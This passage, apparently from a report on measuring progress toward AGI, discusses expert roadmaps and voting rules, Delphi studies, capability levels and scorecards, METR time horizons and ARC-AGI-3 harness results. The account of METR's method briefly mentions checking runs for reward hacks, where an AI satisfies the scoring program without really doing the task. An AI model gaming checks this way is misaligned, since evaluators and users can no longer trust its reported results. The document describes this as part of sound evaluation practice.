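The test was also given more importance by the time it appeared in print, though the task had hardly changed. In 2009 its proposer called it a *pons asinorum*, an old name for the first real hurdle in a beginner's geometry course. In the 2012 article, it could serve as "a Turing test equivalent" for AGI with a body.

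### Everyone had a roadmap already

Participants submitted these scenarios before the workshop, and the article presents those that "one or more participants" found particularly interesting. It mentions no vote. One participant's interest was apparently enough for inclusion, so the list reflects what this group cared about but doesn't show how widely interest in any item was shared. The group also declined to order its milestones, because any order would favour some approaches over others.

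The organisers were disappointed with the outcome. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) draws on Goertzel's later books to explain what went wrong. Goertzel had hoped for a single route but got many, with no way to tell at the outset which is easiest. Participants found it hard to agree on a direction because each advocated the roadmap that suited their own system.

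The published scenarios fit that account. Goertzel had co-written a paper on a preschool for AGI the same year. The school scenario replaces sight and hearing with symbols, which removes what was probably the hardest part for a system based on logic. Such choices may be sincere rather than self-serving. People who think intelligence grows out of seeing and moving will build robots, and will believe that a test without a body measures intelligence poorly. Even so, the milestones that builders propose partly reflect what they are building.

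By 2019 AI had made impressive advances in video games, reading and grade-school tasks, which Gruetzemacher and Paradice count as more than half of the roadmap. They conclude that the roadmap was a much better guide to progress than forecasts were, though they admit that how much true progress there was is debatable. The comparison favors the roadmap because its scenarios had no dates or order, so little in it could turn out to be wrong.

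It is still hard to say which scenarios AI has completed because the group never finished writing the tests. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's win at NetHack would not count toward the video-game scenario because Astra had the source code, which the scenario forbids. AI systems with perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad could presumably handle a high-school textbook, but the school scenario also involves asking classmates what they thought of the AI.

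Adams and colleagues suggested a rough way to score progress. A system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of the competence areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress. Covering half would show very substantial progress, and covering 90% would mean the system was close to AGI. This method gives emotion the same weight as reasoning, an important choice that the group did not discuss.

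### Two days of sticky notes

Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that the Knoxville group had used the wrong kind of meeting. Roadmaps had worked for the semiconductor industry, but there are probably many possible paths to AGI, so they proposed a method that produces a lattice. They adapted it from scenario network mapping, a planning technique from 2005. The lattice has two layers, one for technologies and one for milestones, and arrows show what leads to what.

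The method needs 15 to 20 experts, a large room and a lot of wall space. Fewer than ten people give too little diversity, and bigger groups become chaotic. The basic unit is the event tree. Someone writes a technology on a large sticky note in the middle of a sheet of paper, then adds smaller notes for what must come before it on the left and for what could follow from it on the right. If a technology is too vague to place, the group breaks it into parts. There are four sessions, which fit into two days:

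1. **The present (about three hours).** The experts name the core technologies behind current AI and split into a group for each. The groups list recent milestones, vote on them with stickers and draw event trees for the most important. The facilitator then helps to join the trees with ribbon on the wall.
2. **Paths to the future (about five hours).** The experts describe different visions of how AGI might arrive, then divide in two. The forward group starts from today's technologies and asks what is likely to come next. The backward group starts from the visions and asks what would have to come before them. They post both sets of answers, merge the duplicates and draw event trees in groups of three to five.
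3. **Connecting the two (about five hours).** The groups revise their work and link the trees. Everyone votes on the most important elements, with one colour of sticker for high priority and another for low. The facilitator goes through the results with them to decide what to combine and what to remove, and small groups fill the gaps.
4. **Milestones (about three hours).** After a last vote on the new parts of the map, the experts form a group for each future technology and propose milestones for it. Everyone votes on which are the "most relevant and plausible", and the facilitator guides the removal of unnecessary or unpopular ones.

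In this process, the group chooses milestones last, whereas the Knoxville participants arrived with theirs. This should make it harder for people to promote their favourite test, because each milestone has to belong to a technology that the whole group has already added to the map. They could still do so, since the same people chose the technologies.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice argue that voting frees participants to be creative and offer odd suggestions, because the vote will remove whatever is irrelevant. That is a good reason to vote at the end rather than the beginning. But a vote removes unpopular suggestions, which may include relevant ones. This conflicts with the method's aim of revealing blind spots, which most of the room can't see. If one expert out of fifteen spots a crucial milestone and fails to persuade the others, the vote removes it, whereas in Knoxville it would have stayed.

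All this was still a proposal, based on one development workshop with early-career AGI researchers, and a complete manual had yet to be written. A large majority of the participants found the workshop illuminating and valuable, but their approval is weak evidence that their map was right. The next year, Gruetzemacher (2020), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, developed and demonstrated two mapping methods of this kind as parts of a larger forecasting framework.

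### The same opinions, a different winner

In the sticker votes, each participant gets a fixed number of stickers and may put more than one on the same item. Voting theorists call this cumulative voting, and it can give a very different result from counting how many people support each item.

Suppose ten experts have three stickers each to place on four milestones, A, B, C and D. Four experts put all their stickers on A. The other six each put one sticker on B, one on C and one on D. Now suppose the same experts, with the same opinions, can only approve or not approve each milestone.

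| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stickers each, any number on one item | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Approve or not | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Milestone A wins by two to one when people vote with stickers but comes last when they vote by approval. A facilitator who removes the milestone with the fewest approvals would therefore remove A. A would also lose a head-to-head vote against any of the others by six to four.

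The result also depends on how well the voters coordinate. If the six had agreed beforehand to put all their stickers on B, B would have won by 18 stickers to 12. Four colleagues from the same laboratory, who all want the milestone that suits their system, will find it easier to coordinate than six strangers will.

Merging duplicates can also change which milestone wins, even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose B, C and D are "AI runs a small shop", "AI runs a restaurant" and "AI runs a hotel". A facilitator might reasonably combine them into "AI runs a small business", which would then have 18 stickers and beat A. If the facilitator kept them separate, which would be just as reasonable, A would win.

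Averaging ratings has the same problem. Suppose the four enthusiasts give A five points out of five and everything else two, while the other six give A two points and everything else four. All four milestones then average 3.2, which doesn't show that A divides the group more than the others do.

Which rule is better depends on what the list is for. If the milestones are going into a contract or a regulation, broad acceptance matters most, and approvals measure that directly. If the aim is to avoid missing a warning sign, the case for stickers is stronger, because they let a minority with strong views keep an item alive. Similarly, some companies elect directors by cumulative voting so that small shareholders can win a seat. Organisers could also easily publish the number of people behind each milestone next to its number of stickers, which would show that A's twelve stickers came from four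 people.

### Voting without seeing the others

People who put stickers on a wall can see where the earlier stickers went, and may follow the majority or the most famous person in the room. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers send back a summary of the answers without names, and the experts answer again after reading it. The organisers may repeat this for several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a senior one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment.

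For the 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, the organisers asked experts which questions and methods researchers in AI forecasting should prioritise. They could identify only 32 suitable experts, and 15 answered, nine of them after a reminder. Five of the 15 came from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government.

In the first round the experts answered four open questions, such as which research questions deserve priority. Four facilitators merged repeated answers, grouped similar ones into clusters and put the clusters in order, mainly by how many answers related to each. They shared the result in a document where the experts could comment anonymously. This was the chance for debate that Delphi is known for, and it drew two minor comments. In the second round, 12 of the 15 experts scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.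 Some of the scores were:

| Research question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How do we best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How do we use forecasts to inform decision makers? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions or targets matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting of AI progress be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| How do we aggregate and report metrics? | 4.09 | 4.31 |

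The exact order deserves little weight. Experts could skip items, so the top question had eight importance ratings and the third had eleven, and a single different rating could erase the 0.14-point gap between them. The facilitators had also arranged the list by apparent interest before the experts scored it, which may have influenced the ratings. The experts scored the list only once, so they could not revise their ratings after seeing the group's, as a fuller Delphi process would allow.

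On average, the experts rated whether to measure AI by tasks or by abilities about as important as how to improve the conventions for forecasting questions (3.22 and 3.30). But the standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings scatter, was 1.48 for the first and 0.67 for the second. The experts agreed that conventions were moderately important but were split over tasks and abilities, and that split is probably worth more discussion than most of the items that everybody rated highly.

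Five of the 15 people who chose to answer had not published on the subject but were building forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, while all 17 who didn't answer had published on it. If people favoured their own work, this should have helped the platforms. But prediction markets scored 3.18 for importance and forecasting tournaments 2.99, both well below the average of 3.64 for all methods. It isn't clear how many of the five took part in the scoring, but the low scores are at least some evidence that a private ballot doesn't have to repeat what happened in Knoxville.

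The experts in this study ranked research questions and methods, not milestones. The question closest to milestones, "What are the most important forecasting targets?", was left out of the second round because of a copying error. Still, the organisers thought the process had worked well enough to try on near-term targets, and suggested comparing the results with the questions on Metaculus. They also advised newcomers against practising on real experts, because there are so few of them and a badly run study could lead them to refuse the next one.

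### What a vote measures

The 2019 method asks experts to vote for the most "relevant and plausible" milestones, which combines two questions in one vote. An AI that automates all of AI research is highly relevant but may seem a long way off, while a slightly higher score on a current benchmark is very plausible but may be uninformative. Voters have to trade one quality against the other, and nobody can tell afterwards how they did it. The Delphi ballot was better designed because it had separate scales. Its results show that the experts thought the effectiveness of long-term forecasting was important but also the least feasible thing on the list to study. A single vote would have combined these two opinions into a middling score.

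Votes also favour items that are easy to endorse. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, broad questions tended to score higher than specific ones. "What are the most probable AI development scenarios?" got 4.11 for importance, while a question about the impact of natural language processing on AI capabilities got 3.34, in the bottom quarter. The ratings date from 2020, before language models became the main line of progress in AI, but *Forecasting AI Progress* already called the low score interesting in view of recent advances in language. Nine people gave ratings, and they were judging a research question, so this doesn't prove that the panel underestimated language models. But a rule that removes unpopular items would probably have removed the question.

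The organisers argued that a low score does not make a question unimportant, since at least one expert had named each question as a priority in the first round. They hoped readers would pursue any question they found promising, whatever its rank. It is sensible to treat a ranked list of milestones the same way, as a guide to where most of the attention is, while keeping the low-ranked milestones on the list.

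Another approach is to replace the vote with a more exact question. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an exercise in which each participant wrote a five-stage story running from the present to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Groups of three then discussed the stories, in effect asking each other, "If I saw your story come true up to this stage, when would I expect superintelligence?" On this view, a milestone matters if seeing it would change someone's forecast. A date is also harder to give out of politeness than a sticker vote. The drawback is that each group ends up with its own stories, so there is no common list to track.

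### Who gets a vote

Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, consider the choice of experts crucial to the reliability of any such study. Their own method uses expert interviews and diagrams to find milestones on which many others depend. For milestones toward HLMI, they would invite cognitive scientists, philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal minds, alongside machine learning researchers. Some of these people know the order in which mental abilities appear in children and animals, which few programmers do. By that standard the Knoxville group was narrow, though it included one developmental psychologist, and Piaget and Vygotsky appeared on its axes.

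Cremer and Whittlestone also think that organisers ask experts the wrong question. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of the steps to human-level AI, so asking them to list those steps invites speculation. They do know what goes wrong with today's methods, because they work with those methods every day. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask about these limitations, turn each one into a milestone, and then survey a much larger group to see which milestones are widely accepted. This survey would be a useful check on any small workshop, since 15 people who have spent two days together may agree with each other more than with their field.

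When Metaculus was considering a yearly event to test the most general AI systems, it took a more open approach and invited anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum to suggest how the tests should work. It planned to take the best ideas to AI researchers before deciding. The tasks would change every year, and developers would not see them beforehand. One commenter worried, without much confidence, that a famous test might speed up AI itself, because people are good at raising scores. At least three others at or associated with the research group Rethink Priorities had the same tentative worry. AGI builders in a closed meeting would probably not have raised this objection, because most of them wanted AGI sooner.

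Almost none of these exercises include the people whose lives AI will change. Cremer and Whittlestone want to involve them through methods such as citizens' juries, mainly after experts have identified the warning signs. They point out that people outside a field often quickly learn enough to contribute, and that these people know things about using a technology that its developers don't. It might be worth involving them earlier. For example, a working assistant would have noticed what the executive-assistant test in the previous section left out.

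## How do levels, scorecards and scales divide the way to AGI into steps?

The Knoxville group roughly scored progress by counting the competence areas a system had covered. More recent frameworks do the same kind of counting with better-defined units. Some rank AI systems in levels, and others add up marks for separate abilities. Still others measure how long a task a system can finish, or how efficiently it learns a new one. The frameworks differ on how far AI has come, partly because they treat a system's weak spots differently.

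### Levels

The best-known set of levels is a grid that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, with examples from that year. Its rows rank performance, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
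| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

To earn a rank in the general column, a system has to reach that standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This guards against the common mistake of treating narrow skill as progress toward generality, since a Go program can reach the fourth level of the narrow column without getting any closer to the general one.

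The grid's weakness is that it refers to "most" tasks without listing them, so nobody can look up a model's level. Someone who thinks GPT-6 Astra is a Competent AGI can rightly point to its mathematics, and someone who disagrees can rightly point to the wedding for 100 guests that AI couldn't organise in August 2026. Another Google DeepMind team, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), concede in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that it is still unclear how far AI systems are from matching human abilities.

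In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels. They are chatbots, reasoners (which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools), agents (which can spend days acting for a user), innovators (which help to invent things) and organisations (which do the work of a whole company). At the time, OpenAI placed itself on the first level, close to the second.

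OpenAI's levels are different kinds of activity, whereas DeepMind's rows are degrees of performance, so the order of OpenAI's levels is a prediction that AI will master agency before invention. Events in 2026 don't fit that prediction very well. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, which looks like level four (invention). Yet in the same summer it was unclear whether any AI had organised a child's birthday party, which is a level-three (agency) task.

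### Scorecards

A scorecard splits intelligence into parts and scores each one separately. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and about thirty co-authors proposed one in *A Definition of AGI*. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of those co-authors, explains it. Under this definition, AGI is AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated human adult".

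The scorecard's ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests that the same people tend to do well on. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. Most of the improvement came from handling images and sound, taking in much more text at once, and doing mathematics.

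Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience over weeks and months. Their developers freeze them after training, so nothing they learn in one session carries over to the next. Keeping a long record of recent events in a model's working memory can hide this weakness. Khoja and Hiscott call this a "capability contortion" and don't think it is practical over weeks or months.

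Khoja and Hiscott's analysis suggests that domains worth the same number of points can require very different amounts of work, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that 43% of the work remains. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, and suspect that audio lags mainly because the large companies haven't made it a priority. But they think memory storage, which carries the same ten points as audio, needs a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

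The scores have also become dated, because results on the benchmarks behind the totals change quickly. Khoja and Hiscott listed visual reasoning, intuitive physics, false statements and spatial memory among GPT-5's weaknesses, and backed each with a benchmark. On MindCube, a test of memory for spatial layouts, the score rose from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5.

Burnell and colleagues propose a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

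The two lists overlap only partly. Mathematics is a tenth of the Hendrycks total but is not a separate faculty in DeepMind's list, while social cognition and metacognition are faculties in DeepMind's list but not separate domains in the Hendrycks one. DeepMind's list also leaves out speed, which the Hendrycks list counts, because Burnell and colleagues think it depends too much on hardware and network connections to be purely cognitive. A model that is excellent at algebra but poor at social cognition would probably score higher on the Hendrycks list.

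Where Burnell and colleagues go further is in specifying how to test. Their protocol has three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and stay secret so that no developer can train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
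3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system beats. The ten percentages form its "cognitive profile".

The third stage makes the scores easy to interpret, but beating the median person on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. The true share is larger because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still fall short on at least one faculty. No human may ever have met the strictest profile Burnell and colleagues discuss, which is the 99th percentile on every faculty.

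Tools also complicate testing. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, because developers often don't disclose what goes on inside them and users never interact with the model alone. But a system that can search the internet will do very well on a test of memory for historical facts without remembering any. They therefore require, at a minimum, that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

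DeepMind's framework has not yet produced results for current AI, since its three published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for profiling real ones. Good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good existing tests are fully public. The researchers were working with academics on new tests.

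The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a third scorecard in June 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, where 5 means full human equivalence. Two of the scales cover manipulating objects and robotics, so physical work counts for more here than in the other two scorecards. The first ratings, based on systems from late 2024, put AI at 2 or 3 on every scale, and are now more a historical record than a measure of current AI. The OECD sensibly published the nine ratings without combining them into a total.

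### What an average hides

Suppose, as an invented example, that two systems are each marked out of 100 on the ten Hendrycks domains. System A gets 100 each for knowledge, for reading and writing, and for mathematics, 90 each for reasoning and speed, and 80 each for working memory, memory retrieval, vision and hearing, but 0 for long-term memory storage. System B gets 80 in every domain. Both systems total 800 out of 1,000.

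| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80 | 80 |
| Memory storage counts double | 73 | 80 |
| Memory storage counts half | 84 | 80 |
| Storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 84 | 80 |
| Lowest domain only | 0 | 80 |

With equal weights the two systems tie, even though their abilities are very different. As an executive assistant, A would do excellent work on Monday but have to relearn the boss's name on Tuesday. Small changes to the weights put either system ahead, and the seemingly minor decision to treat memory as one ability instead of two also breaks the tie.

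Under the minimum rule, a zero in one domain gives a system an overall score of zero. Khoja and Hiscott come close to endorsing this rule when they write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, yet their headline figure is based on an average. Their threshold for predicting AGI partly corrects for this. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. A system with nine perfect domains and a zero would get 90%, so a system must earn more than half marks in every domain to pass 95%.

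A strict minimum also has problems. One is measurement error. If a system is good enough in all ten domains, and each test has a 95% chance of showing this, the system has only a 60% chance of passing all ten, assuming the errors are independent. Another problem is that some people would fail. Someone blind from birth would score zero for visual processing but can still have general intelligence. People make up for a missing ability with others, and an AI system may do so too. Whether it can is what matters, and neither an average nor a minimum measures that, though the individual scores at least help readers consider the question.

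Averages also hide differences between skills in practice. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. Anyone watching for AI that automates AI research, which is largely software work, would have identified the wrong leader from the overall score.

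### Time as the unit

The alternative to scoring abilities is to measure how long a task AI can handle. The t-AGI scale, introduced in 2023, does this for general intelligence as a whole. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and spot ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI would sit exams, write short articles and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would found a start-up or write an operating system. Almost no tasks would be left for a scale beyond one year, because people can almost always split a longer project into parts.

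This replaces the yes-or-no question of whether AGI has arrived with a position on a scale. Someone still has to check "most cognitive tasks" at every time length, though, and the scale came without a set of tests. The original estimate was that the AI of 2023 was a one-second AGI and close to being a one-minute AGI.

METR's time horizon uses a similar unit but gives up the generality. The tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all self-contained and all with success criteria that a computer can check. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation produces a figure:

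1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (an average that a few very slow people can't distort much). Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, meaning runs that satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task.
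4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon therefore measures difficulty. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The curve itself is simple. If *t* is the length of the task, it amounts to:

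> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates both separately for each model. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, in the form that METR (2026) published in March:

> horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81, which we can put into the formula to get GPT-5's time horizon at other success rates.

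| Success rate required | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes (METR) |
| 80% | 25 minutes (METR) |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (from the formula) |
| 99% | about half a minute (from the formula) |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by a factor of 5.5, close to the factor of about five that Bloom and colleagues found. The last row should not be taken literally. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The table shows how much a claim like "AI can do two-hour tasks" depends on whether failing half the time is acceptable. It may be for a programmer who checks the work, but it isn't for the executive assistant.

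A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Part of what looks like unreliability is therefore a consistent inability to do certain tasks, and retrying doesn't help with those.

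### How much weight a horizon can bear

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly any harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range it was close to METR's straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and count as equal steps on METR's chart.

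The human data behind METR's time horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate shifted by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how long they take to double. The growth rate could still be biased if better professionals attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that.

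As for the rate itself, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but about 131 days since 2023. (What happens when people extend such a trend to a date is a subject for timeline models.)

By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours of human work, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the task set had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR chose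 to score it.

METR responded with a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced it on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A year earlier, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase since then is about three doublings, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

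If the week is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, and the 50% horizon is still about five times the 80% horizon, the same models would complete tasks of about one working day 80% of the time. That ratio could well have changed on the longer tasks.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither has the kind of clear scoring rule that makes a task easy to train for.

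This makes it risky to apply a working-week horizon to work in general. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks did. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) tries to quantify the difference. Naam used the Epoch index to estimate what METR's chart would imply for particular models, then compared those estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

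Those multiples compare a reconstruction with two companies' own records of much messier work, so the exact figures deserve caution, but their direction agrees with METR's findings. On the older scale, a model with a one-week horizon on software would count as a one-week AGI only if it beat most experts at most week-long cognitive tasks, such as designing a useful test.

### Tests of learning

The ARC-AGI series tests how well a system learns something new, whereas the measures described so far test what it can already do. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so memorising the answers to every exam would not demonstrate general intelligence.

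The first two generations used puzzles made of coloured squares. The test-taker sees a few grids, each with a transformed version beside it, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on earlier ones helps less than it would on an ordinary exam. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part in a 2025 competition on the second generation and that the best team reached 24%.

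The ARC puzzles may have partly measured visual perception. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic. Models did much worse on the larger versions, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the goal from rare signs of success. The games require only basic knowledge, so having read more gives no advantage. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of the games. Scores depend on both success and the number of actions taken. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This leaves out people who failed, so it slightly overstates human ability, as do METR's times, which also come only from successful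 attempts.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows how poorly AI did at first, with scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored low, which puzzled OpenAI given the model's mathematical ability. In July, OpenAI traced part of the problem to the harness. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history once it grew too long. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

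ARC Prize therefore ran GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only notes it had written itself.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the second harness, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference, and even the worst result beat the best one in the standard column by 34 points. The model had improved enormously and the harness then closed most of the remaining gap, so The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. GPT-5.5 scored under 1%, while Astra scored 62.7% with its notes alone. OpenAI's own fix only tripled Sol's low score.

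ARC Prize now reports both scores. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. The second harness is arguably closer to the human conditions, because the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code. That result is harder to defend as a comparison with people, who had no such tools, and ARC Prize attributes it to the model and its tools combined.

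In the harness that kept its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the strongest models grasp how a game works, they tend to play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to be the last difference to disappear, since an AI might solve a game but need far more trial and error than a person. The models are still more expensive than people. Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

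ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone, though not proof of AGI. By its definition, a system that can't learn a simple game as efficiently as a person isn't an AGI. But a system that can may still be unable to learn to run a shop, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is now considering how the next generation of tests might measure open-ended invention and AI that improves itself.

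## Why do experts disagree about which capabilities count?

In September 2026, few people disputed GPT-6 Astra's test scores. Some concluded from them that AGI had arrived, some that it hadn't, and at least one that there was no way to tell. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which abilities count. People have different endpoints in mind and different theories of what intelligence is. They also disagree about whether today's methods can supply what is still missing, and some have something to gain from a particular answer.

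### Different endpoints

Paid work is the standard for Nils Nilsson and in OpenAI's charter. The best argument for this standard is that AI researchers don't get to decide which capabilities count. An employer who needs the accounts done doesn't care how the bookkeeper thinks. An ordinary job also tests many abilities at once, including some that nobody would think to put in an exam.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable work under the charter depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also says the standard puts productivity above care and ethical judgement. For example, looking after a toddler is economically valuable work when a nanny does it, but arguably not when a parent does. A defender can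 reply that the charter requires only "most" such work, and that most unpaid tasks have a paid version somewhere.

A harder problem is that the standard changes as machines improve. Once machines do a job cheaply, the price of that work falls, and the work that still pays well is whatever machines can't do. Anyone using this standard should probably base it on the jobs that existed at a particular date and what they were worth then.

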